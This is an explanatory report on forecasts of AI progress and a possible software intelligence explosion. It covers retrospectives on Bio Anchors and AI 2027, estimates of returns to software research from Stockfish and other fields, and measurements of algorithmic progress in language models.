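Retrospectives disagree about how good the anchors were. Alexander thinks the extreme ones roughly cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible case, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computing power needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. We can't yet tell from the data who is right. Alexander calls Cotra's median date too late largely because forecasters now expect earlier dates, but those forecasters may also be wrong.

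The record is more informative about an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expected a new paradigm to make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Alexander finds that this had not happened by early 2026. There was a jump around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, but Alexander considers it too small to have caused much of the forecast's error. The lack of a larger jump supports the assumption that capability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute, but it doesn't show how much compute is enough.

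### AI 2027 in its first year

Capability forecasts are easier to check when they name intermediate results. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described progress from 2025 to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including the arrival of useful but unreliable coding agents.

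The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

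The grade for coding ability depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The research organisation METR measures this ability by how long the tasks that AI can complete take people. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory on their published graph, which contained an error.

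The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace is 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted, so Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories. They are less certain about how much capability a given amount of computing power produces. Their scenario, AI 2027, erred in the opposite direction from Cotra's forecast, which underestimated growth in effective compute. AI 2027 was roughly right about computing power but expected several results too soon.

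Other forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. In a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. The respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the group's later model to account for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

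### The feedback loop

AI 2027 also predicted "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research. Uplift was behind schedule, mainly because the AI Futures Project (2026) lowered its estimate of the starting level. It explained that, when it published the scenario, it had not seen METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which open-source developers took longer over tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Its estimate for late 2025 is now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Staff at Anthropic have since reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, but Lifland and Kokotajlo think the effect on research as a whole is much smaller, because experiments still need computing power.

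In Davidson's equations, a contribution this small would be almost impossible to see in the data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, the effective compute for running AI researchers then grows by about 2.0 log points a year. If AI can do 2.5 per cent of research tasks, as Crox assumed, and human research staff grow by 0.25 log points a year, Davidson's simplified equation gives extra growth in research effort of 0.025 × (2.0 − 0.25), or about 0.04 log points a year. With r at 1.25, that would eventually add about 0.05 to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The estimates of that growth quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* differ by much more than this, ranging from 1.04 to 1.39, and the post argues that they do not measure the same thing.

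The unexpectedly fast progress in algorithms could reflect either higher returns to research (r) than Davidson assumed or faster growth in research effort. If effort grew by 0.20 log points a year, Davidson's rate for the period before wake-up, then efficiency growth of 1.10 log points a year would imply an r of 5.5 and a very sharp acceleration under full automation. Crox kept r at 1.25 and assumed that effort had grown by 0.88 log points (2.4-fold) a year, which fits the efficiency record equally well. Determining which explanation is right requires data on research effort as well as on efficiency.

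## Computer chess as a test of returns to research

Computer chess is one of the few fields with detailed records of both research effort and efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used these records to make the most careful estimate of r from a single field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, calls Erdil and colleagues' study the most detailed to date on the returns to software research.

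### Strength, efficiency and effort

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* plots a yearly Swedish rating list of chess programs that begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. The list alone does not separate software progress from hardware progress, because each year's top program ran on the hardware of its day. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, provides better data on software progress. Since 2013, its developers have estimated how much strength successive code changes have added, while the task, winning at chess, has stayed the same.

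Research effort is usually harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they could not build a matching series for research effort. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a platform that runs test games on donated computers. Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests completed per day, averaged over 30 days.

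Chess strength is measured in Elo points, on a scale where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, running the program 1 per cent faster adds about 1.43 points in long test games. Erdil and colleagues extend this rule to gains of any size:

A₂/A₁ = exp(ΔE / 143)

Here ΔE is the gain in Elo points. A gain of 100 points counts as a doubling of efficiency, as if the new version could match the old one in half the computing time.

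### Four methods

The ratio of growth rates gives an r of about 2.4 for chess, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. The ratio is reliable near a balanced growth path, but chess was far from one. With the exponents that Erdil and colleagues estimated (λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476), the growth rate of efficiency was falling by about 17 per cent a year, since 0.476 × 0.55 − 0.392 × 0.23 = 0.17. The ratio is therefore inflated by fast early gains that 23 per cent growth in testing could not have sustained.

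Linear regression uses the whole series. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation, with its constant θ restored, gives

log g_A = log θ + λ log R − β log A

so a regression of the growth rate on effort and efficiency estimates both exponents. The method requires frequent observations, and efficiency must rise in every interval, because a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression there.

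The equation also shows why λ and β are hard to estimate separately. Suppose effort grows smoothly by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 16 per cent. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, rising effort raises the growth rate by 8 per cent a year and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by 8 per cent. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each effect is 16 per cent. The growth rate is constant in both cases, so the data fit both pairs equally well and determine only the ratio λ/β, which is 0.8. To estimate the exponents separately, researchers need to see how progress responded when effort surged or stalled.

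Real data are rarely that smooth, but they can come close. If log A and log R have a correlation of c, the effective number of observations for estimating the exponents separately is multiplied by 1 − c². In Bloom and colleagues' US data, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are equivalent to about three.

Maximum likelihood adds random noise to the Jones equation and finds the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It can handle temporary declines and sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. But it needs plenty of data and a good description of the noise. Erdil and colleagues found that a seemingly minor change in the noise assumptions could alter λ, β and r substantially. For the American economy they obtained an r of about 0.25, close to the result of Bloom and colleagues, but could not rule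 out a λ of zero, which would mean measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

Bayesian estimation can work with a single observation because it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters, and updates it with whatever data exist. Erdil and colleagues chose a very wide prior, with a median r of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5. With so little data, nobody can check whether the model fits, and the result depends partly on the prior, especially on the assumed initial rate of progress.

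### The estimates

For chess, Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of efficiency and daily counts of tests. These two series were much less closely correlated than the American series, so they could estimate the exponents separately by maximum likelihood. Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a 12 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. This probability accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the model or the data.

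The number of tests had a statistically significant effect on progress (p = 0.004), but the evidence is not overwhelming. Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the record. The remaining 20 per cent was about 16 times as probable under this model as under one in which effort had no effect. They chose the split so that the 2020 jump fell in the data used for fitting.

The other four software fields had only one average rate of progress each, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

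| Field | What became more efficient | Ratio of growth rates | Estimated r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Running time | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Running time | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Running time | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

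The chess range comes from the standard error, and the other estimates are medians. Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error. SAT solvers look for variable values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints.

Epoch AI's summary of the study describes none of the four medians as significantly above 1, although the range for SAT solvers starts at 1.28. But SAT solvers have the weakest efficiency data. Another paper stated that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and hardware efficiency usually doubles every two years, so Erdil and colleagues inferred that the efficiency of SAT solvers had doubled every two years too.

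Erdil and colleagues conclude that returns to software research could be high enough for hyperbolic growth, which diverges in finite time, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, which has the best data, and considers it weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, but still finds an r above 1 "very plausible" across the fields as a whole. Shah and colleagues consider hyperbolic growth plausible enough that AI developers should prepare for it.

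### How measurement errors move r

A modest error in measured effort is enough to raise the chess estimate of r above 1. If a rising share of tests only repeated old ideas, real effort would have grown more slowly than the number of tests. If real effort always grew at a fraction m of the measured rate, the model would fit equally well with λ/m in place of λ, and r would become 0.83/m. It reaches 1 when m is about 0.83, which means real effort grew by 19 per cent a year instead of 23. Over ten years, the number of tests would have risen about eightfold and real effort slightly less than sixfold.

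The number of tests could also understate growth in research effort. It leaves out the computing power used to train Stockfish's neural networks and outside help, such as data from another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, which the Stockfish project calls essential for that training. If effort actually grew by 30 per cent a year, r would be only 0.63.

The definition of effort matters even more in computer vision. Efficiency there doubled every nine months, growing by 0.92 log points a year, so a ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew by 0.64 log points a year. The effort series that Davidson used for vision grew by only 0.20 a year, which would give an r of 4.6 with the same efficiency trend. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning. This definition is narrow, so their count probably starts from a low base.

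Errors in estimated efficiency have a similar effect, because r is proportional to the growth of log A. If the log of Stockfish's efficiency grew 21 per cent faster than the Elo formula implies, r would be 1. The Stockfish project's own tests suggest that the formula can be much further off. The project recommends the 1.43-point rule only for speed-ups below about 5 per cent. It has also measured efficiency more directly, by giving an older version extra time until it plays as well as a newer one. In long games, Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about 16 times as much time to match Stockfish 17, from 2024. With equal time, Stockfish 17 is 164 points stronger from one set of openings and 72 points stronger from another. The formula converts these leads to efficiency gains of only 3.1-fold and 1.7-fold.

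In short games, Stockfish 14 needs only about six times as much time, yet Computer Chess Index (2026) puts the rating gap at 113 points, compared with 61 in longer games. This is probably because strong programs with plenty of time draw most of their games, so extra speed raises their ratings less. Extra time also helped less as the programs improved. In one of the project's tests, 20 per cent more time added 38 points to Stockfish 7's rating but only 25 to Stockfish 15's. A fixed conversion therefore probably understates recent progress the most, which would make ideas seem to get harder to find faster than they did. The comparison between Stockfish 14 and 17 overlaps only with the end of the data, so it doesn't give a corrected r, but it suggests that 0.83 is too low.

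Effort may also be partly a result of progress, if developers and volunteers run more tests when the program is improving quickly. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an "instrument", something that affects progress only through its effect on effort. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one, and they do not know in which direction the problem biases their estimate.

### From chess to frontier AI

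Chess has one advantage over vision as a guide to AI research, which is that the chess data measure the efficiency of running a program, as the threshold at r = 1 requires, rather than the efficiency of training. Stockfish's developers also work somewhat like AI researchers, proposing changes, testing them and keeping those that help. Their record includes a change of method, the 2020 switch to neural networks.

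But a chess program has a single, fixed task, while AI developers also want their models to do things that earlier ones could not. Forethought considers new capabilities much more important than doing old tasks more efficiently, and regards chess as less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition. The chess estimate (r = 0.83) has better data behind it, but the image recognition estimate (r = 1.44) comes from a field more similar to frontier AI, so the choice between them depends partly on which of these matters more.

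Measuring effort by tests creates a further difficulty, because tests require computing power as well as ideas. The Stockfish project reports that Fishtest can use tens of thousands of processor cores. If AI systems took over the developers' work while the number of cores stayed fixed, they could propose far more changes, but the cores could not play many more games. A more efficient Stockfish would not help much either, because the test games have set time limits, so better software produces stronger play instead of shorter games. The chess r describes how progress responds to more tests, which AI labour alone could not supply. Even an r above 1 would therefore not show that a chess project run by AI would speed up on a fixed stock of chips.

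Modellers have nevertheless used the study to calibrate models of AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, cites it for software returns of about 1.25 and gives computer vision and chess as examples. This is between the study's estimates for the two fields, 1.44 and 0.83. Since *GATE* sets λ to 0.4, an r of 1.25 implies a β of 0.32. The chess estimate would imply a β of 0.48, which is too high for a software intelligence explosion.

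## How fast language-model algorithms have improved

Language models are a closer guide to frontier AI than chess programs are, but their efficiency is harder to measure. Stockfish's developers can play an old version against a new one, whereas retraining old language models at today's scale would be very expensive. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from released models, often without knowing how much computing power developers used to train them. As with chess, any error in the estimate of algorithmic progress carries over in full to the estimate of r.

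### The historical baseline

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), as reported in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. The central estimate equals 0.99 log points a year, or a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, which modellers often round up to a tripling.

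The method starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its size and training data:

loss = e + a/N^p + b/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The constant e is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

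Ho and colleagues added time to this equation by letting the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with a model's publication date. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attribute the difference to better software. If effective size grows by n log points a year and effective data by d, the compute needed for a given loss falls by n + d log points a year. Algorithmic progress is therefore measured as a residual, the improvement that size and data do not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain.

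Errors in the model also end up in the residual. Anson Ho, the first author, has since criticised the method in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) for assuming that all developers have equally good software at any given time, although some clearly have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but it made little difference. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

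Even so, 8.4 months is a reasonable historical baseline. The estimate covers more than a decade in which people did nearly all the research, and it measures one fairly well-defined quantity.

### Later estimates

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Log points per year | Interval for yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
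| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Training compute for tasks of a given length | about 3.5-fold | 1.27 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Cost of running a model at a fixed test score, net of cheaper hardware | 3.22-fold | 1.17 | 1.54 to 6.75 (90%) |
| Anson Ho (2026) | All training compute for a fixed capability | about 10-fold | 2.30 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

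Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker as covering the "entire stack", including post-training (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length). Ho classifies the estimate as mostly a measure of pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, comes closest to what the threshold at r = 1 requires, because it concerns running models rather than training them. It used the prices of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing hardware improvements of about 1.3-fold a year, it found the 3.22-fold gain. Tadepalli points out that this figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, April 2024 to November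 2025. Unadjusted prices for a fixed capability have fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, but those declines also reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes small models better.

Ho's tenfold figure, published by Epoch AI, is a rough personal judgement that includes post-training. It draws partly on studies that measure how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level falls across successive models. Aaron Scher used this approach in 2025 and obtained a median of 16-fold a year. But each trend usually contains only a handful of models, so a single pair can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. This pair alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

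Less extreme comparisons still suggest rapid progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. High test scores may partly reflect training aimed at the tests, though Ho thinks this accounts for only a modest part of the measured progress.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold yearly gain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models have fairly similar designs.

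### Retraining with older methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | What the component does | Efficiency gain |
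|---|---|---|
| SGD to AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.87-fold |
| Normalising after each layer's main operation to normalising before it | Keeps signals inside the model in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | Represents the order of words | 1.44-fold |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Transforms signals within each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Layer normalisation to RMSNorm | Simplifies the normalising step | 1.09-fold |
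| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | Sets the size of the adjustments over time | less than 1.05-fold |

The gains were generally smaller than those claimed in the papers that introduced each method. Gains from separate changes also did not multiply together, as most estimates assume. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once to approximate the original transformer of 2017, the individual results implied a 3.43-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Testing changes one at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each one contributed.

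Together, the tested methods account for less than a tenfold gain in small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other papers that the methods they did not test add less than another tenfold. One of these is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word and saves at most about half the training compute. The combined gain is below 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' method gives for 2012 to 2023.

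Most of the difference comes from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and the older LSTMs in a range of sizes. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Each design followed a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + k/T^s

where T is training compute and k is a constant. The exponent s was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer rises as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. This is a stronger effect than the reviewer of Davidson's draft had pointed to, since an exponent of 1.18 implies only 1.5-fold growth. The approximation of the 2017 transformer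 had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes in design barely altered the slope.

A second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put most additional compute into larger models. Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, increases both equally. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws, rather than experiments, to calculate the benefit of this change. It is nearly tenfold at the scale of recent large models and grows roughly as the square root of compute in still larger runs.

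To turn these results into a history, they assumed that the training compute of leading models had followed its past growth of about 4.2-fold a year. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. This is the product of a 2,700-fold gain from scale-dependent changes and a gain of only about 2.6-fold that is independent of scale. The total falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 3.2, which could reflect better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or many small, untested innovations.

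A revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, leaving about 1,300-fold for the scale-dependent changes. The total depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. Making that difference 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, changes the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, these totals equal yearly gains of 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold, so the yearly rate varies much less than the total. In both cases, most of the gain still depends on scale.

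The main weakness is the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs of about 10^23 FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Earlier evidence is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that transformers scale better, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several designs, including one that combined an LSTM with a transformer.

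### What happens if compute stops growing

If these results hold at larger scales, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at twofold, so by that measure progress is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers could mistake one old invention, whose lead over the method it replaced grows with compute, for a steady supply of new inventions.

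This matters for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. The standard model is C = A · T, where C is the level of AI capabilities and T is training compute. Here a doubling of A is always worth as much as a doubling of T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, in suitable units. Capabilities are then 50 × 100 = 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capabilities to 10,000. Doubling A again has no effect because there is not enough compute to make use of the better algorithms, so capabilities stay at T² until T grows.

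The same equation shows how the historical record could mislead researchers. Those who assumed the standard model would calculate algorithmic efficiency as C/T. Once A exceeds T, C/T equals T. If compute grew fivefold in a year, they would measure a fivefold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything. Dividing that improvement by the growth in research effort would give a high r that doesn't measure what more research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

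The real situation is less extreme, because a scale-dependent invention still brings an immediate gain at whatever scale developers have reached. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer today, for example, would save a great deal of compute without new chips. If compute were fixed, gains from old inventions would stop growing and progress would depend on finding new ones. Gundlach and colleagues identify only two large scale-dependent changes in more than a decade. Tadepalli calculates that their 2.6-fold scale-independent gain amounts to 0.09 log points a year, less than a tenth of the historical baseline. As an estimate of progress on fixed compute, 0.09 would be too low, because it assumes that researchers will never find another invention like the transformer.

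Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the argument that progress would stall. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for designs that did more with a fixed amount of compute, and no reason to look for designs too large to test. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research responds to which inputs are plentiful.

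Ho thinks large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues' reply weakens that inference, but the retraining results give it some support. Many researchers have worked with small budgets, and the best-known methods still produced less than a 100-fold gain in small models over more than a decade. But Gundlach and colleagues chose methods that had become important in language models generally, so they may have missed techniques that help only at small scale. The experiments also cannot show how fast progress would have been if researchers had taken a different direction.

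Ho, writing for Epoch AI, concludes that existing models of a software intelligence explosion have two errors that work in opposite directions. Many assume algorithms improve about threefold a year, which Ho considers too low, but they also attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort. Ho now considers an explosion less likely, though still possible.

### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of it does. Developers trained early language models on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, adjust the mix of sources, and add synthetic data, which other models generate for a particular purpose. They also spend a lot on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

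Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can produce large efficiency gains. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute, a gain of more than 30-fold if the compute used to train BERT is excluded. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't let developers go beyond that model with the same compute. Gains of this kind raise the measured rate of progress but do little to drive a feedback loop at the frontier.

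Evidence on ordinary text suggests smaller effects. Li and colleagues (2024) reported a tenfold gain in efficiency from a carefully filtered dataset, but most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. A tenfold gain would be more than enough to close the gap between the retraining results and the 22,000-fold estimate, but it would not explain Ho's million-fold difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very rapid progress.

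Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law that separates gains in the use of data from gains in the use of parameters, and they attributed most progress to data. Ho now considers this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Evidence from 2025 may be more informative. Ho observes that capabilities improved that year even though training compute grew little, and better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can.

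If data is the main source of progress, a fixed stock of chips might be less of an obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help produce data for post-training, including the simulated tasks on which models practise. But better data may work best at large scale, in which case the fixed stock of chips would again limit progress. If progress came from data that people wrote or checked, their work should count as research effort too, but there are almost no estimates of how much laboratories have spent on it.

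## Forethought's 2025 estimates

A value of r measured among human researchers does not apply directly to a laboratory where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In 2025 Forethought published two papers that start from data on human research and adjust for these differences. In the first, published in March, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software progress would speed up by itself. The second, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates how fast that progress would become and how far it would go.

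Eth and Davidson base their estimate of r mainly on the five software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. They add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The efficiency of these algorithms on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while American employment in programming and degrees in computer science grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an r of about 4, which they treat with particular caution. After allowing for new capabilities and for gains made after the main training run, they arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. With hardware fixed, they reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

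### Adjusting r step by step

Davidson worked through the adjustments one at a time in a forum comment before either paper appeared, and the August paper keeps almost all of them. The adjustments start from the r of 1.4 for computer vision. The last column of the table shows the resulting r if that row's adjustment is left out, counting the final step as a 30 per cent cut.

| Step | Change | r after this step | Final r without it |
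|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, as measured | – | 1.4 | – |
| Better models as well as cheaper ones | × 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Gains after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No growth in experimental compute | × 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns that worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The first adjustment is the largest upward one. The vision data measure savings in training compute, but a developer can spend those savings on training a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden therefore count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden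 settle on 2. This step also converts training efficiency into efficiency at doing research, as the threshold at r = 1 requires.

The factor of 1.45 covers fine-tuning, prompting and tools. In the forum comment, Davidson guessed, without a derivation, that these methods would multiply r by between 1 and 2, and he took a value near the middle.

Davidson and Houlden then reduce r because researchers have had more computing power for experiments every year, which would not be the case in a software intelligence explosion. They cut r by only a quarter because they think the most useful experiments are those near the scale of the largest models, and the number of such experiments has hardly grown. Since their model gives labour and experiments equal weight, this cut implies that the number of useful experiments had grown only a third as fast as the number of researchers, in log terms.

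As hardware grew, researchers could also pick easy improvements that work only at each new scale. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden apply an adjustment of 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's doubling time for efficiency in image recognition (9 months) to OpenAI's (16 months). They use this comparison because OpenAI held performance fixed. But Epoch AI's study covered progress to 2022 and OpenAI's only to 2019, so scale may not explain the whole difference. The later retraining experiments on language models suggest a larger adjustment. If only the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified would continue on fixed hardware, this step would reduce r from 3 to about 0.3, assuming nobody would find another invention like the transformer.

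The last adjustment assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits and that r falls evenly to zero on the way there. Starting from 1.7, r therefore falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude. At a pace of one every two years, software gains about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by 0.51. In the forum comment, Davidson instead multiplied 0.17 by six to get 1.02, then reduced this to 0.5 to allow for gains after the main training run, leaving a placeholder where the reason should have been. Subtracting the full 1.02 would have left r at about 0.7. Three is the right multiplier for six years at the stated pace, so the published figure follows from its assumptions, but it depends on full automation arriving around 2030, and a later date would mean a lower r.

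Together, the two upward steps multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward steps multiply it by about 0.3, so the final value is close to the starting one. Removing either upward step would bring the final value below 1. The final value is also very close to the 1.25 in Davidson's 2023 model, but this is weak confirmation because Davidson chose the adjustments both times.

Davidson and Houlden use a log-uniform distribution for r, ranging from a third of the median to three times the median (0.4 to 3.6). This puts 58 per cent of the probability above 1, which is the basis for their statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more critical, and blames the disagreement between experts on flawed data and models in the empirical work so far.

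### The initial speed-up

Research would become faster as soon as AI took it over, whatever the value of r, because there would be much more labour. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as the point where a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour.

Their own equation turns this into a speed-up of 15. It raises thinking speed to the power of 0.5, the weight of labour relative to experiments, and 30^0.5 is about 5.5. The number of copies has a smaller exponent because λ also applies to it. With λ at 0.6, that exponent is 0.3, and 30^0.3 is about 2.8. Multiplying 5.5 by 2.8 gives about 15.

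Surveys give figures of the same order. Five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, software would improve about 10 times faster. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28. The team behind AI 2027 asked researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of the computing power. The typical answer was 40 per cent, and the team used it to derive a speed-up of 21. The team also estimated speed-ups of 5 for an AI that only codes better than people and 417 for one that surpasses the best researchers.

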